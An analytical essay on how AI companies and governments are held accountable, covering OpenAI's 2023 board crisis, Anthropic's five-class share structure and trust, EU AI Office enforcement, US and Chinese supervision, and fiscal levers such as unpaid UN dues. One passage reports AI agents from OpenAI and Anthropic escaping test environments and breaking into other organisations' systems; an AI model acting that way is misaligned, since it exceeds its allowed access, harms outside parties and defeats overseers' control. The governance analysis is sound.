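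OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and the company's survival was only a means to that. Some people think the directors made a reckless decision and deserved to lose their seats for it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. That danger alone would not show that the directors had failed in their duty. Staff complained in their letter that the directors had told executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Employees and investors were bound to find that outrageous, but a trustee could say it in good faith if they could also explain why. The board never explained it convincingly.

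The restructured board had the law firm WilmerHale review the affair. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded that a breakdown in trust caused the dismissal and that Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI restored his seat on the board and published only a summary of the findings.

### Who chooses the directors

A company's board is a borderline case between hierarchical and supervisory accountability. It can fire the chief executive as any boss would, but most directors are outsiders who meet occasionally, and Keohane classed boards as supervisors in his 2003 list. The board's own accountability is more clearly supervisory, because a separate body chooses the directors, whether that is a large group of shareholders, a foundation or a trust.

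At an ordinary listed company each share carries one vote, so investors who own most of the shares can replace the board. Technology founders often avoid this by keeping a class of shares with extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

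If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with any fraction *s* of the shares above one-eleventh, or about 9.1% (10*s* > 1 − *s*). In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned between 13% and 14% of Meta, which gave him about 61% of the votes. He is also Meta's chairman and chief executive, and his votes let him replace the directors who could fire him. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's filings with the US communications regulator in the early 2020s reported that he held a little under half of the equity and nearly four-fifths of the votes.

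Neither man has a superior who can dismiss him. Outside shareholders can sell their shares or pay less for them, but that is market pressure rather than hierarchical accountability. Giving them more votes might not help the public much. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at outsiders' expense.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit holds the kind of control that the founder holds at Meta. In its October 2025 restructuring, on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California imposed conditions, the OpenAI Foundation took about 26% of the new for-profit company. Its control does not depend on that stake, because it alone can appoint the company's directors and can replace them at any time. On paper this is about as strong as supervision gets. In practice, the Foundation has few independent people to use this power. When the restructuring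 closed, every director of the company also sat on the Foundation's board, so they would have had to judge their own decisions and, if those were poor, remove themselves. The Foundation also chooses its own directors, so no larger body of members or voters can replace them.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has tried to keep its founders in control while putting somebody above them. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the structure as "novel", and the structure has five classes of share.

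| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and also the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in all | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on matters that go to shareholders generally | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
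| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

For every 1,000 votes that Class A shareholders cast, the founders' single share carries about 1,004, so the founders win even if every Class A vote goes against them. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Outside investors hold less than 49.9% of the votes because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each.

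The founders keep 50.1% of the votes even if the company issues new shares or they give some of theirs away. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% in total. That stake would carry about 17% of the votes under the ten-vote system, but the founders would keep their majority under Anthropic's.

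If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, so a serious disagreement would give ordinary investors real influence. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that the founders may choose to give up control ten years after the company goes public.

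The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above them, and Anthropic describes it as an independent group of financially disinterested trustees. Four of its five seats are filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders elect the other three.

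On a full board, the four directors whom the trust elects could outvote the founders' three and dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the seven founders. But all four would have to agree, and the trust does not fully control one of their seats. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote.

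Suppose this director sides with the founders in a dispute over safety. The trust tries to replace her, the committee objects, the staff vote to keep her, and Amodei survives by four votes to three. Mowshowitz (2026) seems to have this scenario in mind when he writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

The employee vote appears to formalise what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, as 凤凰网 reports. It improves on those events in one respect, since OpenAI's staff had to threaten to wreck the company to be heard, whereas Anthropic's will have a recognised right to judge one decision. It is less certain that they'll judge it by the right standard, because employees whose wealth and careers depend on the company's growth may not want directors who would slow it down. The vote would also take place exactly when the trust and the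 founders disagreed.

Even a united trust could meet the same resistance as OpenAI's old board. Amazon and Google have no votes, but Anthropic runs on their computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation. By that standard, the power of OpenAI's board failed, and the trust's power has not yet been tested in an open conflict.

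### Agents, trustees and the end of the chain

Under the principal and agent model, a director who ignores the wishes of whoever appointed them has failed. Meta's board fits this model well enough, since Zuckerberg is in effect its principal. A director who did exactly what he wanted would be doing the job, even if what he wanted was dangerous, because under this model directors are judged only on whether they carry out their principal's wishes, not on whether the principal deserves that power.

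Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are closer to trustees. They exist to serve a purpose and are supposed to defend it when investors or executives want something else. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This is a broader standard than most companies accept. But the people materially affected are not accountability holders, because they cannot elect a director, sit on the trust or call for a vote.

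The trustee model also needs somebody to judge the trustees, but Anthropic's trustees fill vacancies themselves. According to 凤凰网, once the founders' control has ended, the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to abolish it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. Holders of a little over 15% of the shares could therefore block a shareholder vote to abolish it. Making trustees this hard to remove prevents investors from replacing them the first time they block a profitable model, but it also protects complacent or mistaken trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. If he is right, the danger is that the trustees will not recognise a bad decision and nobody will be able to replace them with people who would.

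The experience of 2023 suggests that trustees' weakness is the more urgent problem. Trustees who cannot be fired are of little use if staff, founders and suppliers can stop their decisions from being carried out.

In AI companies, hierarchical accountability applies to ordinary employees, although the OpenAI dismissals show that the standard used can be disputed. It applies partly to a chief executive whose board could gather the votes and information it needs and be willing to act. It does not apply to a founder with a majority of the votes, or to members of a foundation or trust who choose their own successors, so only someone outside the hierarchy can hold them accountable.

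### Governments and international secretariats

Governments have the longest hierarchies. An official who misuses an AI system, or a soldier who uses one against orders, has superiors who can demote, discharge or prosecute them. The hierarchy runs up through a minister or commander to the head of government, who has no superior. In a democracy, voters, parliaments and courts may remove the head of government through other accountability mechanisms, but in an autocracy there may be nobody who can. Hierarchical accountability works equally well on subordinates in both systems, because it only requires that they fear for their careers.

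Hierarchical accountability does little for outsiders, because superiors punish disobedience, and harm to foreigners counts only if someone higher up objects to it. The US officials who cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no reason to fear their superiors if the administration wanted the order.

People in a chain of command can also refuse orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, and a civil servant can delay, complain or resign. A government that gave their work to AI agents would remove many of the people who might resist, without making the person giving the orders any more accountable. So hierarchical accountability applies to officials and soldiers but not to the head of government, and it may weaken as governments use more AI.

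International secretariats are under tighter hierarchical control. Grant and Keohane's example of the mechanism is the UN Secretary-General's authority over UN staff, and the World Bank also has an inspection panel that checks whether its staff follow Bank policies. An AI laboratory run by a group of states would probably have a director-general who could dismiss its scientists, and a similar panel could report on their work to the director-general and the member states. Everyone at the laboratory would then be subject to hierarchical accountability except the director-general, who would answer to the member states.

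## Supervisory accountability to regulators, legislatures and member states

In Grant and Keohane's supervisory accountability, one organisation acts as principal over another, as the World Bank's member states do over the Bank. A founder with a majority of the votes, a trustee who helps to choose her own successor and a head of government have no boss who can dismiss them, but another organisation may still have the right to judge them.

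Grant and Keohane's table lists no companies under supervisory accountability, but elsewhere they write that firms face supervision at home because states charter them. OpenAI and Anthropic exist as legal persons because Delaware registered them, so they can hardly deny that the state may attach conditions. Regulators fit the principal-agent model only loosely, because no regulator asked OpenAI to build a language model, and a company that obeys every rule still works for its investors. Like a principal, though, a regulator has a standing right to set standards, ask questions and seek penalties on its own initiative, whereas a court has to wait until somebody brings a case.

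### Supervisors, and evaluators who can only warn

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, like an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this, but argue that bank supervision works for reasons that Anthropic's plan leaves out. The bank does not pay its supervisor, so it can't cut off funding over findings it dislikes. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product, block a dividend, make the bank raise more capital or withdraw its licence.

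Mild supervisory measures work because harsher ones may follow. A bank answers a polite letter from its supervisor for this reason, so the supervisor rarely needs its harshest powers. An evaluator's warning, however well founded, is backed only by publicity.

Supervisors can fail even with strong powers. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening. A regulator has an obvious reason to blame its powers after such a failure, and we can't tell from this case alone whether FINMA lacked adequate powers or the will to use them.

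Supervision can also fail when regulators rely on the company for information. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. AI regulators will be tempted to do the same, because AI companies employ so many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each leading laboratory, paid from a pooled fund and able to stop a short published list of actions. The list would include starting a training run above a certain size and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The power to stop these actions would make the supervisor a check on the company, but to hold the company accountable it would also need a bank supervisor's power to penalise past conduct.

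Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States soon followed with a similar body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both began by testing models that companies chose to share, with no power to block a release. Agence Europe describes a similar arrangement in the EU, where Anthropic offered the cybersecurity agency ENISA access to its Mythos model. A company that offers access can withdraw the offer or choose which model to show. But an institute's findings are valuable to a regulator that can impose sanctions, and in August 2026 the EU gave one regulator the right to test models and punish their makers.

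### The European Commission

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among those risks.

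For the first year the Commission could only talk to the companies about these duties. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to enforce them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a series of escalating measures much like a bank supervisor's. The office can demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or the Commission's panel of independent scientists issues an alert, it can evaluate the model, with access that may include the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market.

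The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and Christoph puts Alphabet's maximum at more than €9 billion. A company can avoid a dispute over a fine by offering commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can then make those commitments legally binding.

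The procedure gives companies a fair hearing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August covers a company's access to the file and its right to answer preliminary findings in writing. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed complain that it gave them no similar chance to answer one of the allegations against them. Staff like them can now report possible violations through a confidential European Commission tool for people who work with AI providers.

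The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic were an obvious concern because their AI agents had escaped from tests that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

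On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission was still at the lowest level of enforcement.

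Some lawyers think it cannot climb much higher in these cases. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development that a company carries out on a model before putting it on the market.
2. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them.
3. So the Act did not govern the tests, and the Commission cannot punish the companies for running them badly.

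The first premise covers only models that were not yet on sale, so the argument is weaker if a company was testing a model it had already released. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase is an awkward description of a sealed test that leaks into the real world by accident. Bloomberg's sources gave a different reply, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording gives them some support, because Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks from *developing* those models, as well as from selling and using them.

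The Commission seems to have the better case against a company that already sells advanced models in Europe, but a much weaker one against a laboratory that keeps its strongest model to itself and sells nothing there. Enforcement is so new that no court has settled how far the exemption reaches.

The AI Office is also small. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. A European association of small technology firms called Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in "silence". A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted "constructive dialogue" with providers.

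The Commission may start gently without being timid. It opened proceedings against X within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, but fined nobody in the first year. Its power is limited more by the fact that a sales ban hurts only companies that sell in Europe. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut foreigners off from a model on its own, and if Europeans already cannot buy a model, the Commission cannot use the threat of a sales ban against its maker.

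Supervisory accountability therefore covers companies whose advanced models are on sale in Europe, though the Commission has not yet shown that it will use its sanctions on them. It only partly covers models still in the laboratory, because the two sides disagree about whether the standard applies.

### American supervisors

American supervisors rely heavily on powers that predate frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

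The FTC can get good access to information by subpoena. The standard it applies is more unusual, because much of the law on deception holds companies to what they have told the public. A company may rewrite its voluntary safety commitments whenever it likes, but it risks FTC action if it tells customers that it follows them while ignoring them. This makes voluntary commitments partly enforceable, though a company that promises little gives the FTC less to enforce.

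The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It seeks an order, often by agreement, and can then demand heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire it. The FTC does poorly on this test, since President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. A president who can dismiss commissioners can protect a favoured company or pursue a disliked one, and to outsiders either would look much like ordinary enforcement.

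Some states have passed laws specifically for frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It assigns oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

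These laws define a standard and produce information, but their sanctions are small. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could owe the EU up to $300 million, while a $1 million penalty would equal less than an hour of its revenue. California's law includes no power to recall a model. Congress could also override the states, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

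The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise one company, OpenAI, more closely. They oversee charities in their states, and because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the company needed them not to object to its 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions that October. Under them, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on questions of safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not directors of the company.

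These conditions address the problem that a foundation choosing its own directors has nobody above it. An attorney general can go to court if the directors betray the charity's purpose, which makes the attorney general an accountability holder. The arrangement is unusual because the attorneys general won the conditions by bargaining when OpenAI wanted something from them. That bargaining was a negotiation constraint, but it left a standard by which they can judge OpenAI's later conduct. They still depend on OpenAI for much of what they know. Google, Meta and Anthropic are not controlled by charities, so they have no equivalent supervisor.

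American authorities can hold the companies only partly accountable through supervision. Their right to supervise is recognised, and they can compel the companies to disclose a good deal of information. But most companies are either held only to promises they chose to make or face penalties too small to matter to them.

### Whom Chinese developers answer to

Chinese AI companies answer to the state, and through it to the Communist Party. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values". If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The state can sometimes appoint a company director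 as well. In 2021 a state-backed investor gained that right by taking a 1% stake in a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large AI developer.

This is probably the strongest supervision any AI company faces in terms of information and sanctions. Companies do not dispute the state's authority in public, but doing so would be unwise, so nobody can tell how freely they recognise it. The measures also cover privacy, discrimination and intellectual property, but the state sets the priorities, and political control is a high one. A company that helped the state monitor the state's critics would be meeting the standard. Grant and Keohane's principal-agent model fits this case well, but it offers no way to object to what the principal wants.

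The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and not to a company's internal research. European lawyers are claiming a similar exemption for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the most capable unreleased models could fall outside the main published rules in both places. The Chinese measures also do not protect foreign users of Chinese models. Rost left China out of his comparison of AI governance because he could not read the regulations in Chinese, and English-language judgements about how officials apply them deserve some caution for the same reason. Chinese regulators supervise developers on the state's behalf, so it is also important to know who supervises the state.

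### Legislatures, and the states nobody supervises

In a democracy the legislature supervises the executive. It can call ministers and officials to testify, demand documents and investigate. Parliaments can bring down a government with a vote of no confidence, and the US Congress can impeach a president. Legislators may punish a decision for being foolish even if it was legal.

For a government that holds advanced AI, information is the condition for accountability most likely to fail. Legislators cannot question a decision they have never heard of. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider military and intelligence systems the most likely to cause irreversible harm, and they expect governments to publish the least about them. They propose that governments classify the content of a record but never its existence, so that legislators would at least know what to ask about.

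The sanction is also unreliable because it usually requires a majority. When the executive's party controls the legislature, the majority may not want to impose it, and the minority can do little more than write letters. A legislature firmly controlled by a ruling party, as in China, is even weaker. Legislators also answer to their own voters, so even determined ones have little reason to act for foreigners.

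Grant and Keohane think outside organisations supervise governments only in weak states that depend on others for money or have broken down. Poor countries accept conditions from the World Bank and the IMF, and the United Nations took over some of the work of government in parts of the former Yugoslavia. States typically agree to such supervision only when they are in great difficulty, and even then they often evade the conditions. Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which was neither a great power nor dependent on aid, expelled the UN's weapons inspectors in 1998.

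Grant and Keohane allow one major exception, the World Trade Organization, whose rulings can oblige even powerful members to change their laws. This exception weakened in December 2019, when the organization's appeals body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments.

Nuclear inspections suggest that their claim is somewhat too strong. Germany and Japan accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and neither is considered weak or dependent. But they do so as states that have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections.

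AI governance may be heading the same way. In October 2026 the EU was backing an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises reports that the US government opposes international regulation and that President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Such a body would most need to supervise the US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers.

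Legislatures hold democratic governments partly accountable, but what they most often lack is information and a majority willing to act. Outside bodies do not supervise the United States or China, and the states weak enough to accept such supervision do not have frontier AI.

### Boards of member states

Grant and Keohane think supervision works best in international organisations. Member states appoint the executive boards of the World Bank and the IMF, and the boards can limit what the staff do or help to remove the head. Grant and Keohane also include the European Commission among the organisations that state officials closely supervise, so the companies' most powerful foreign regulator is itself supervised. The Commission explains that a separate EU authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, enforces the AI Act for the AI systems that EU institutions themselves use.

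An international AI laboratory with a board of member states would formally meet all four conditions. The states would be the recognised accountability holder, and the founding treaty would set the standard. An inspection panel could provide information, and the board could cut back the laboratory's powers or replace its director. The standard might be harder to apply than it looks, because Grant and Keohane note that people judge such organisations by their members' interests, their founding purposes and changing ideas of benefit and harm, all at once. Sharing a powerful model widely might please the laboratory's poorer members and alarm its richest one, and the treaty might reasonably be read to support either sharing the model or withholding it.

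Governments would also need enough engineers to understand what the laboratory told them, and the European Commission is finding that hard even with a large budget and a legal power to demand answers.

An international AI laboratory would be accountable mainly to its most powerful member states. When environmentalists wanted to change the World Bank's lending for dams in the 1980s, they worked through political institutions inside member countries. That route is open only to people whose governments have influence on the board, or who have allies in countries that do. Farmers whose valleys were flooded needed somebody in Washington to take up their case, and people harmed by the laboratory's AI would probably need the same.

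## Fiscal accountability to those who provide the money

No outside body supervises the United States or China, but governments, companies and international organisations all need money. Fiscal accountability relies on that need, because a funder can demand reports and cut the budget.

### Parliament's purse

English kings in the seventeenth century could not pay for a war out of their own income, and by long custom they needed Parliament's consent to levy new taxes. Charles I governed without Parliament for eleven years, partly by charging the whole country "ship money", a levy that had previously fallen on coastal areas in emergencies. Then a war with the Scots cost more than he could raise alone, so he had to recall Parliament in 1640, and its members used the session to attack his government. By the 1660s Parliament was voting money for a particular war and appointing commissioners to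 find out how it was spent.

That later arrangement meets all four conditions of accountability. The king accepted that Parliament granted taxes, the purpose of the grant set the standard, the commissioners gathered information, and Parliament could refuse the next grant. Charles I had avoided this kind of control for eleven years by raising money without Parliament's consent.

Investors also provide money, but most are not funders in this sense. In discussing NGOs, Grant and Keohane treat a campaigning group as fiscally accountable to its donors if it has a few large ones who watch what it does, while a group that appeals to the general public competes in a "market for donors". A funder gives money for a purpose and can ask what became of it, whereas a shareholder who dislikes a company's conduct can sell the shares to somebody else, and the company keeps the money.

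### Conditions on military AI

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for military AI into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and shut it down. Each system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses in one place. No AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

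These rules would repair two of the four conditions. The Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but has never clearly defined the phrase, so the standard is vague. The records and the log would give legislators information they now lack. But by mid-October only the House had passed its version and the Senate's was still in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), so there was nothing to enforce. The draft also relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, which might leave it struggling to test the weapons properly.

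Most of these rules govern the Pentagon's conduct without putting any money at stake. Provisions that begin "None of the funds" are stricter. One such amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee in June, would stop the Pentagon from spending anything on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. A ban like this has some force because US law makes it a crime for officials to spend money that Congress has not provided, though apparently nobody has ever been prosecuted for it.

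Congress enforces its conditions unevenly. The authorisation act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The reports go to the defence committees, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon complies. The act for 2026 used money more directly by withholding a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until he gave the committees unedited video of military strikes on boats near Latin America. Congress could use the same method to obtain records of an AI system's targeting, though that provision did not concern AI.

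The device works only if Congress passes detailed budgets. In fiscal year 2025, the US military operated under a stopgap law for the whole year for the first time, as the Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A stopgap mostly carries on the previous year's funding, so lawmakers had to send the Pentagon advice on how to spend the money. "Good luck getting DoD to adhere to this," an analyst told Robertson (2025), in *Republicans offer defense spending tips after punting on a budget*.

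Legislators sometimes give away their power over spending. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee say the House's 2027 defence spending bill would let the defence secretary cut $1 billion across the department without consulting Congress, on the assumption that AI tools will save that much. They oppose the bill, so their description is not neutral. If it is accurate, the bill would loosen Congress's control over the budget because of expected savings from AI.

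Refusing money is a form of accountability only when the funder is judging what the recipient has done. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the Pentagon's new command for autonomous warfare depends for its start-up money on a budget bill that may not pass. If the bill fails, the lack of money would be a check on the command but not fiscal accountability, because nobody would have judged anything it did. It would be fiscal accountability if Congress cut the command's second budget because the command had misused the first.

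### States that pay their own way

A state that needs no aid can ignore outside funders. Grant and Keohane found such autocracies very hard to hold accountable, citing North Korea, Myanmar, and Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which could raise money for illegal purchases. They add that large, powerful states do not depend on subsidies from others either. The United States and China both pay for their own military AI, so a foreign government that objects to it has no payment to withhold.

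Domestic funders matter more, but AI could weaken them too. Parliament had power over the king because he needed money from many taxpayers, who wanted something in return. If AI systems came to do much of the work in an economy, a government could collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies, or from its own. It would then have less reason to listen to everyone else. This is speculative, but states that rely on oil revenue already have some of the same freedom.

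Fiscal accountability applies only partly to democratic governments. The legislature has the right to hold the government to account and can sanction it by withholding money, but it often lacks information about military AI and has not yet settled what standard to apply. Fiscal accountability does not apply to an autocracy that can raise money without the consent of a legislature that is free to refuse.

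### The UN's unpaid dues

Grant and Keohane's example of fiscal accountability is withholding UN dues. The United Nations charges each member a share of its budget, based mainly on national income. It charges the United States 22% of the regular budget, the largest share, and China 20%. At the end of September 2026, the US government was $1.31 billion behind on the regular budget and $2.95 billion behind on peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). In October, an Indian diplomat put all members' unpaid dues at $1.46 billion for the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping (Bhardwaj, *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion*, 2026). The United States therefore owes about nine-tenths of the regular debt and seven-tenths of the peacekeeping debt.

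Some of the American debt is old, because Congress capped the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25% in 1994 and the UN charges slightly more. The US has deliberately withheld much of the rest. The Trump administration paid nothing in 2025, then $160 million in February 2026. In April it reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the UN made reforms that included changing staff pensions and abolishing more senior posts. In August it notified Congress of a plan to pay $850 million, according to the Associated Press's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). Some Republicans in Congress thought the plan too lenient.

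The pressure had already shrunk the UN. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and it cut some 2,900 posts on 1 January. In July the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget 10% lower than the previous one. But *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that a smaller budget doesn't help if members still fail to pay it. In early July the UN's controller warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August. He told Xinhua, in *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), that an old rule had made matters worse by requiring the UN to return unspent funds to members, including funds it had never received. The Assembly suspended that part of the rule for four years.

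Withholding dues clearly hurts, but it is less clear that it counts as accountability under Grant and Keohane's definition. States accept a legal duty to pay when they join the UN, and the Charter gives the power to set the budget to the General Assembly, not to any one member. A state that stops paying because it dislikes a policy is breaking a rule it accepted in order to enforce demands that other members may not share, which looks more like bargaining. Voluntary contributions, which finance bodies such as the UN Children's Fund, are a much clearer case of accountability. Donors owe nothing in advance, so they are entitled to ask for results and to stop giving if they don't see them.

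Some of the American demands are ones any member could reasonably want, such as open audits and protection for whistleblowers. In the 2026 law that funds the State Department, Congress held back 10% of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reported progress on matters such as these. It also told the department to obtain written agreements giving US auditors access to the financial records of every international organisation that receives the money. In June the department reported that it had no such agreement with any UN body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). The United States got job cuts from the UN more easily than information. A deal in the late 1990s tied payment of American arrears to reforms, and one result was a lower American share of the regular budget.

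Much of the harm from the UN's budget cuts falls on people who neither set the budget nor withheld the dues, such as those who depend on its human rights work. In December 2025 more than 40 countries complained that the cuts fell disproportionately on that work.

### What the same lever would do to an AI body

If governments created an international inspectorate for advanced AI and financed it as they finance the UN, its largest contributors would probably be the states with the most to hide from it. If inspectors reported that an American or Chinese laboratory had broken the rules, that government could stop paying and call it a protest against waste. Other members could make up the shortfall for a small inspectorate, but they have not done so for the UN. China has put milder pressure on the UN. It pays its dues in full but months late, largely because it wants control over UN issues, according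 to JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026).

Members could protect the inspectors by funding them several years in advance, or by building up a fund that no single state could withdraw. Either measure would also protect inspectors who did their jobs badly. As a compromise, members could agree to cut the inspectorate's budget only by a collective vote after an audit. The funders could then punish the inspectorate together, but no single state could withhold money over an unwelcome finding.

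A joint laboratory that built frontier AI would be far more dependent on its funders, because it would need far more money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That is about 150 times the UN's annual regular budget, although many of the agreements run for several years. Only a few governments could finance anything comparable, and they would expect to control it. But a successful laboratory could sell access to its models. Once sales covered its costs, its member states could no longer discipline it by withholding money, and would need some other power over it.

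Fiscal accountability works better on international bodies than on any other kind of holder, as long as they depend on contributions. In practice, these bodies answer to the contributors whose money they need most, and an international body that held advanced AI would probably do the same.

### Who funds an AI company

Most of the money behind AI companies comes from investors, lenders and customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital "bets on speed", so its providers will not let the companies slow down. Even a large backer with the power to withhold money would therefore tend to judge a company by the wrong standard for safety. Once a company goes public, as Anthropic plans to, many of its investors can simply sell their shares.

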